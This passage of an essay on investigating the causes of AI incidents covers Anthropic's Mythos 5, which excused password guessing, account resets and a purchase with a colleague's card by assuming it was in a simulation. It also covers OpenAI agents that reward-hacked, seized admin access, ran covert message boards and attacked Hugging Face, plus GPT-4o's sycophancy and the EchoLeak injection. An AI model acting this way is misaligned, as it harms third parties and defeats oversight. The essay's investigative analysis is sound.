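| Late | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the excuses were minor. In 42.1% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed a rule. In 18.6% it made up a reason to give up, and in 15.5% it guessed at the answer key. Only 0.5% involved the excuse from the real incident, that the surroundings were fake. If the graders flagged about 2% of episodes, that is roughly one in 10,000 of all episodes. Anthropic saw nothing in training nearly as severe as the incident.

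A second scan looked for reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused by saying it was in a simulation. It found them in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's episodes, mostly in a group of tasks where the model operates a website or an application. Some of these tasks were faulty, and the intended solution wasn't available. The model then tried other things, such as guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other people's accounts or making up data. In one episode it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox (a closed test environment).

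In those episodes the model was right, because the websites were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that because so much training takes place in simulations, its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would be a habit generalised from training on something else, and it fits what Mythos 5 wrote during the incident. Anthropic could test this by training a copy of the model without the faulty tasks, but it reports no such experiment. One comparison counts against a simple version of the idea. Late in training, Opus 5 made this excuse more often than Mythos 5 (in 0.21% of episodes in the affected types of task, compared with 0.14%), yet it behaved much better in later tests.

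### What a steady rate can hide

Anthropic infers from the first set of figures that reinforcement learning was not obviously rewarding biased reasoning, because the rates did not rise. If training had consistently rewarded excuses, the model should have made more of them. This is a fair argument against a large and steady reward for excuses, but much weaker evidence that the training played no part, because opposing pressures can keep a rate level at any stage of training.

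Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios to provoke severe biased reasoning and ran each five times, with a grader model scoring the results from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5's median score improved from 5 to 1 between the early and late parts of its reinforcement learning, but the share of its training episodes with mild excuses was 2.7% in both. The count of mild excuses did not reflect a large improvement in the behaviour that mattered, and presumably it could also fail to reflect a deterioration.

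A rate per episode also depends on how often the model has reason to make excuses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the tasks early in training are faulty and the model makes excuses in 20% of those, which gives 2% overall. Later, engineers have repaired most of the faulty tasks, so only 4% are faulty, but the model now makes excuses in 45% of these. The overall rate has fallen slightly, to 1.8%, even though the model is more than twice as likely to make excuses when a task is faulty. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the tasks in which it saw such behaviour. If some of that work happened while Mythos 5 was still in training, a similar increase could be hidden in its figures.

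Counting mild and serious cases together can also hide a rise in the serious ones. OpenAI had published an example two weeks before Anthropic's assessment. It measured how often AI agents sent each other unauthorised messages during a training run that contributed to one of its research models. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. Anthropic did separately check the most relevant excuse, that the situation was simulated. In the affected types of task, risky acts that Mythos 5 excused this way fell from 0.65% of episodes early in training to 0.14% late, which makes a hidden rise in that excuse less likely.

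Anthropic could test this more directly by comparing the scores of attempts at the same task in which Mythos 5 did and didn't argue its way around a rule. OpenAI traced its models' use of "goblin" this way, by comparing outputs from the same task with and without the word. If the attempts with excuses scored higher, training was pushing Mythos 5 toward making them, whatever the trend. Anthropic's assessment gives rates but not this comparison.

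Even that would cover only direct rewards. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend). In a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's models on another company, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did so in any run. Training that encouraged cheating had also led to much worse behavior. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason some of its models try to escape from sandboxes more often than others, but it has not confirmed this.

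### Two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic also trains its models on what it calls alignment environments, tasks designed to teach a model where to stop. Engineers might take an ordinary task, make it impossible for a legitimate reason, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

When Anthropic was training Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few such environments. Staff were unsure of their quality, and had little evidence that they would help and some weak evidence that they made the model lazier. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. For the version without them, it also changed the rewards to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation between earlier training runs. Employees found it much more usable,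 and Anthropic released it.

Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the environments was a mistake, and says the omission probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Its main evidence is a later experiment in which researchers resumed training from a checkpoint partway through reinforcement learning, using a larger and more varied set of alignment environments. They then gave the resulting model the same kind of simulated test for biased reasoning, where lower scores are better.

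| Version | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 6 | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4 | 4.1 |

Because both later versions started from the same checkpoint, this is better evidence about training than any of the counts. It shows that Anthropic could have made a model with less biased reasoning. But the researchers used a set of environments they had expanded since the release, so the result doesn't show how much the few early ones would have helped. The released model had also improved on the checkpoint, from 6 to 4, without any of these environments.

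The change to the rewards further complicates the original choice. A model that loses points for asking questions may become more willing to continue when it is unsure, which is roughly what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic doesn't suggest this, and a penalty for *unnecessary* questions need not have that effect. But the two versions differed in both their environments and the penalty, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each. That would take four versions, as with the two repairs to the hospital's model.

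Biased reasoning can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored worse on biased reasoning, yet in simulated hacking exercises whose only solution was out of bounds, they took a severely harmful action in 21% and 22% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The exercises weren't identical, but the gap is very large. Mythos 5 may have been more reckless, or it may have been skilled enough to get further.

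Newer models do better on both measures. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have median scores of 1 for biased reasoning and took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs. Anthropic wasn't tracking biased reasoning while it trained them, so the improvement came from changes made for other reasons, and Anthropic can only suggest which changes were responsible. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they realised they were being tested.

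Allspaw's objection to hindsight applies to ending the chain at "staff put usability before safety", because the staff saw only a small difference in test results that could have been noise. It is more useful to ask why the difference looked so small. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test. The follow-up work also suggested that the alignment environments were not particularly to blame for laziness, so the company may have given them up to avoid a problem they hardly caused.

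### The open connection

A separate branch of the analysis concerns configuration rather than training. Anthropic identifies the configuration error that left the exercises connected to the internet as the proximate cause of all four incidents, and believes none would have happened without it. The company has since set requirements for partners and installed monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. These measures work regardless of why a model misbehaves, just as a hospital bar-code reader can catch a medication error whatever its cause.

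Correct network settings would not have prevented the UK institute's incident. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was their standard practice at the time, and it went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Agents often need the internet to do useful work, so a company that fixed only the network settings would leave its users exposed to the model's recklessness. Better training would not remove the need for correct network settings, because the better-trained models still caused severe harm in about a third of the simulated exercises.

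### Impossible tasks at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, names four behaviours that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

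OpenAI has more direct evidence about rewards than Anthropic, because it found episodes in which misbehaviour was rewarded. In one, a model had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, it had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The model gave itself more control over the computer, changed the time and again succeeded. Such probing beyond the limits of the task became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model.

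The rewarded examples and the rising rate are together good evidence that training encouraged the habit. But OpenAI has not reported training a copy of the model without those rewards, and says only that they "may have contributed" to what happened at Hugging Face. In both examples, the people who designed the tasks evidently set up scoring that checked the result but missed how the model had obtained it. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that examine how a model did a task and reward it for stopping safely, or for asking for clarification when a task is broken. Anthropic's change to Mythos 5 had penalised some clarifying questions, so both companies will have to teach their models which ones are worth asking.

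In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed more reasoning, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more than its products do, to measure the most they could achieve.

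Outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, reached a similar view of the tasks after spending six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that impossible tasks drove the agents to explore widely for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected it to disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check.

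The difference affects the choice of remedy. Hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them, but removing the impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would take away much of the reason to cheat. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI, so that part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

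### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using a shared software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

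On 4 July, the agents' activity made that service unavailable. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weakness they had used and rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the board was. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had made another board. OpenAI did not connect its models with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

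Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. OpenAI's two documents, published the same day, describe it differently. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. The shorter post says they "should have", which, unlike "could have", acknowledges that somebody ought to have acted.

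Neither document explains why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, or why the observation from May didn't reach the people who dealt with the outage in July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those processes. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains of a "distinct lack of self-reflection" in the technical report, particularly about decision making and safety culture. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, though Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited agents to the intended weakness.

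This branch has produced some of the most specific remedies. OpenAI is writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it had not used them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight of this incident, so the result probably overstates how well the monitors work. Even so, running a monitor over recorded activity takes far fewer resources than retraining a model.

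### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had already published an account of a release decision that went wrong. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained what it had missed in a post on 2 May.

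The post gives more than one cause in training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought users' ratings had probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

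OpenAI also asked why it had released the model, a question a team could skip if it only adjusted the rewards. The model had done well on standard tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision the post describes as "the wrong call".

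The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, as the new reward did. If training had taught the model to please people at their own expense, the trial would still have produced good results. A hospital that checks its model's summaries against doctors' summaries has the same problem when both leave out allergies. Mythos 5 passed in a similar way a year later, when Anthropic's staff preferred the version that was easier to work with.

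OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the trials looked good. It also planned to build sycophancy tests into its release process. A developer can adopt both remedies without knowing how much each training change contributed.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A well-known case from health care shows that a single choice can have wide effects. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the programme's staff asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

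The researchers examined the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. Around the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for the white patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified, instead of 17.7%.

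The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it accurately predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white ones. The researchers attribute the gap to factors such as poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. The algorithm learned that pattern correctly, but its users read a forecast of low spending as a sign of good health.

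The useful answer here was that somebody had chosen cost as the thing to predict. "The model learned it from biased data" would also be true, but it could easily lead someone to ask for more data. More records of the same kind would only have helped the algorithm predict the lower spending more precisely.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models on the same data and changing only the target. For the model that predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% for the model that predicted avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% for the one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Since all three models used the same patients and records, the choice of target must account for the difference.

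The engineers had ordinary reasons for choosing cost. Insurers already have the figures, the care programmes were partly meant to save money, and other companies, non-profit groups and government agencies had built similar tools also based on cost. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year. Asking "why" again would therefore shift the analysis from one company's engineers to common practice across the industry.

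The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, the Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The two teams then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The study did not name the product, but journalists identified it as one sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Within days, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth asking it to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. Optum replied that the cost forecast was only one of many pieces of information that hospitals should use to choose patients. In 2021, Obermeyer and other researchers published a guide for organisations that use such algorithms, advising them to write down what each algorithm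 should predict and then find out what it actually predicts.

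## What investigators outside the developer can establish

Obermeyer and colleagues worked outside the company that made the algorithm, but they had patients' records and could train their own models to test the effect of the choice of target. A hospital that buys a language model is usually in a worse position. Suppose the vendor in the allergy case keeps the training summaries, reward scores and checkpoints to itself, and only the vendor can afford to retrain the model. The hospital's team then has to stop asking why when it reaches the model, however skilled its investigators are. It can still find out a good deal before that point.

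### Tests that need no access to training

The team can start with the text the model received. If the hospital's software saved it, anyone on the team can check it for the allergy line. They can also easily read any instructions the hospital wrote, though a vendor may keep its own part of the prompt secret.

Next, the team can run the same record many times through the same version of the model, since vendors update their models and a newer version may behave differently. Even if 20 new drafts all mention the allergy, the model might still omit it fairly often. A model that omits it 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of mentioning it in 20 drafts in a row.

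The team can also change one thing in the record or the instructions and compare the results. This experiment can show that a word limit or the position of the allergy line affects how often the model leaves allergies out, but not why training made the model sensitive to either. The hospital could also test its human checks by planting omissions in practice drafts and counting how many its doctors catch.

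Only the vendor can count omissions in the training summaries, score pairs of drafts with the original reward, compare checkpoints or run a removal test.

Some of the evidence is also kept only briefly. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A hospital might want such an agreement to protect patient privacy, but it would then need its own logs to reconstruct a failure.

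### Three kinds of factor

Ezell and colleagues draw on the study of human error in fields such as aviation to propose a framework for investigating AI agents. In their framework, system factors are features of an agent's design and training that stay the same wherever people use it. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an unclear request or a faulty tool. Both can lead to cognitive errors, which are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

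| Factors | Possible example in the allergy case | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training summaries omitted allergies | System prompts, documentation, change logs, logs from the surrounding software |
| Contextual | The doctor asked for a very short summary | User prompts, information the agent retrieved, details of its tools |
| Cognitive | The model overlooked the allergy or misjudged its importance | The model's written reasoning, outputs and actions |

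The model's reasoning and outputs can also help with the first two kinds. Investigators who want to reconstruct the incident also need to know the model's exact version and settings and have access to it.

Ezell and colleagues list 13 possible problems with training data, feedback and learning methods, and "the model learned it" could refer to any of them. They include gaps in the data, feedback that rewards the wrong goal and the loss of something the model had learned earlier. To tell which problem occurred, an outsider would need the developer's change logs, which should record the data, feedback and methods behind each new version. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep these logs and show them to investigators on request.

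The paper uses "cognitive error" for a visible flaw in what an agent does, without assuming that the agent thinks as people do. The third row needs some care because a model that overlooked the allergy would write the same summary as one that misjudged it. The hospital could ask a fresh copy of the model to list the allergies in the record. If the copy misses penicillin, the model probably has trouble finding the entry. If the copy names penicillin, the model can read the entry but may still have overlooked it while summarising 30 pages. Similarly, Mythos 5 explained away signs of the real internet during its run, but recognised them when it considered them one at a time.

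Ezell and colleagues' worked case is EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could establish from public information that the software around the model had failed to filter the email or block the reply. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Better filtering might help in either case, but the right change to training could depend on which explanation was correct.

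Public databases have even less information, since they draw largely on news reports. The AI Incident Database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", which is close to "the model learned it" in technical language. With the developer's records, an investigator might find that the instructions to human raters had skewed their feedback.

### What incident reports ask about causes

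*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes single-incident causal analysis as reconstructing what happened in one event and why, including technical, organisational and contextual factors. Its two examples for AI are the agent framework and a demonstration in which language models inferred candidate causes from incident reports and arranged them in a fault tree. The fault-tree method can suggest branches, but a cause inferred from a report still needs checking.

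They also found no agreement on whether incident reports should contain enough evidence for a causal analysis or just identify incidents that deserve one. The forms differ accordingly. On the European Commission's form, reporters at first give only what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leave definitive root causes for the final report. On the OECD's form, reporters state from the start whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose from categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error.

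Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template. Reporters first describe what the system did, without causal explanations, and enter suspected causes separately. They mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, but they don't mark causes this way. Instead, they describe the suspected factors in their own words and tick them on a list that includes "unknown" as an option. A reporter who had counted omissions in the training data and one who had guessed would tick the same box for a data issue, and neither would be asked for evidence. An older classification of AI failures, which the paper also describes, is better on this point because it labels each technical cause "known" or "potential".

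### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has one set of reporting rules for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires a report on a serious incident to include "a root cause analysis with a description of the model's outputs" that led to it. The developer must also describe "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any safety measures that failed or were circumvented.

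The code doesn't define when such an analysis is sufficient. It sets no standard of evidence for a cause and requires no particular test. The level of detail must suit the severity of the incident, and developers must record any required information they don't yet have. Ezell and colleagues complained that a draft of the code didn't explain how to conduct the analysis, and the final text doesn't either.

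The deadlines let a developer report and fix an incident before explaining it. The first report is due two to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm, and can omit the root cause analysis. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report, which must contain the analysis, is due within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, even if it hasn't found the cause. A developer could plausibly satisfy the wording by listing the inputs, naming the safeguard that failed and attributing the rest to pretraining, without ever running a removal test.

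A regulator can ask for more than a hospital can. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request information and obtain access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a spokesperson's description of the questions, which cover the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, the changes each company has made, and reports that new models are harder to monitor. None of these questions would require a developer to show how training produced the behaviour. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity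 to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

The rules for high-risk systems, which could cover some hospital software, start later. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says they start on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for the other. These rules apply to serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act neither defines a plain "incident" nor requires anyone to report one. If a pharmacist noticed the missing allergy before the patient received penicillin, the hospital would probably have to rely on its own records to learn from the near miss.

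### Access by agreement

Outside evaluators have obtained much more information than customers get, but the developer set the terms. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and answers from its staff. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Their first visit lasted two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

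OpenAI also chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. It let them quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, though their private report contained more than 100. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report. They stand by their findings, but admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. A commenter on the report wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. If companies won't agree to this, the commenter wanted legislation to require it after severe incidents.

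METR, which led the investigation, had already described what a full root cause investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar incidents. Removal tests would allow a deeper investigation. METR expects all this to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries first to establish the basic facts. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was one of these narrower inquiries and did not cover training.

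### The missing allergy as a branching record

The hospital's first analysis followed a single chain of four links and ended with an order for better data. With the same limited access, the team could instead follow five branches. It could examine the source note, the instructions and the model's behaviour to learn why the draft lacked the allergy, and the doctor's review and the tests the hospital ran before buying the model to learn why nobody caught the omission.

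Each link gets one of four marks. "Observed" means someone has seen it in a record or in repeated runs. "Tested" means someone has changed one thing and measured the result. "Inferred" means the link fits the evidence, but nobody has checked it. "Unknown" means the team has no evidence for choosing between the possible answers. The findings below are invented.

| Branch | Link | Mark | Who could test it |
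|---|---|---|---|
| Source note | The model received the allergy, near the end of a 30-page record | Observed | Hospital IT staff |
| Source note | Moving allergies to the top cuts omissions from 8% to 4% | Tested | Hospital IT staff |
| Instructions | The prompt set a 200-word limit and didn't mention allergies | Observed | Hospital IT staff |
| Instructions | Adding "list all allergies" cuts omissions from 8% to 1% | Tested | Hospital IT staff |
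| Model behaviour | The model omitted this patient's allergy in 7 of 20 new drafts | Observed | Hospital IT staff |
| Model behaviour | The model learned to omit allergies, from its summaries, its reward or something else | Unknown | Vendor |
| Clinician review | The doctor approved the draft without opening the record | Observed | Ward managers |
| Clinician review | The doctor would have noticed if the screen had shown the allergy list | Inferred | Ward managers, using planted omissions |
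| Purchasing tests | The hospital judged trial drafts against doctors' summaries | Observed | Purchasing team |
| Purchasing tests | Those summaries omitted allergies too, which hid the fault | Inferred | Purchasing team, by checking them against the records |

A mark applies only to a link, so the connection between two links needs its own evidence. For example, the team has observed the word limit but hasn't shown that it caused any omissions. The extra instruction worked, but it might also have worked without a word limit. To test the limit, the team would have to remove it and change nothing else.

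"The model learned it" is now one row out of ten, and the team can ask the vendor questions about it. The easiest to answer is what share of the training summaries left out an allergy when the patient's record listed one. The team could also ask whether the reward gives a draft a lower score for an allergy line than for a harmless sentence of the same length. The hardest to answer is how far omissions fall when the vendor restores the missing lines and retrains from the checkpoint before fine-tuning. If the vendor refuses to answer, the link stays unknown, and the hospital can write the questions into its next contract.

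Meanwhile, the hospital can act on the other branches. It can change the instructions today, show doctors the allergy list beside each draft, and judge future trials against patients' records. Its software could also copy the allergy list into every summary without using the model, which would work whatever had caused the omission. The tests on the model need repeating after each update, because an instruction that works with one version may fail with the next.

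### When to stop adding branches

The obvious objection is that a record like this takes time and has no natural end. Five rounds produce 62 links if every "why" has two answers, and 363 if it has three. Few hospitals could draw a causal tree like Card's for every faulty draft. A team that tried might also neglect the simple fix it had already found.

Rasmussen's stop rules still apply, since every investigation has to end for some practical reason. The team can choose its reasons openly and write down which one ended each branch. It could reasonably stop following a branch when any of these is true:

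1. A tested remedy is working, and no likely answer to the next "why" would change it.
2. Someone else holds the evidence for the next test, and the team has sent that person a specific question with a date for the reply.
3. The next test would cost more than the harm it could plausibly prevent.

Suppose the hospital writes 1,500 summaries a year for patients with allergies. An omission rate of 8% means 120 missing warnings a year, and the new instruction reduces that to about 15. If the software also copies the allergy list into each summary, the number should fall close to zero. Learning how training produced the omissions would then help patients with allergies only a little more, but it could help much more with items nobody has thought to put in the instructions, such as a blood thinner. The questions to the vendor are therefore worth sending, and the team has reason to test in the meantime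 whether the summaries include a few other important items.

The third reason is the easiest to abuse, because people tend to judge an error by the harm that followed. The team should estimate what harm the omission could have done, even if this patient never received penicillin. The second reason could also become a new way of saying "the model learned it" and moving on. If the date passes without an answer, someone at the hospital therefore has to decide whether to keep using the model with that link still unknown. A new type of omission or a reply from the vendor would be grounds for reopening the branch.
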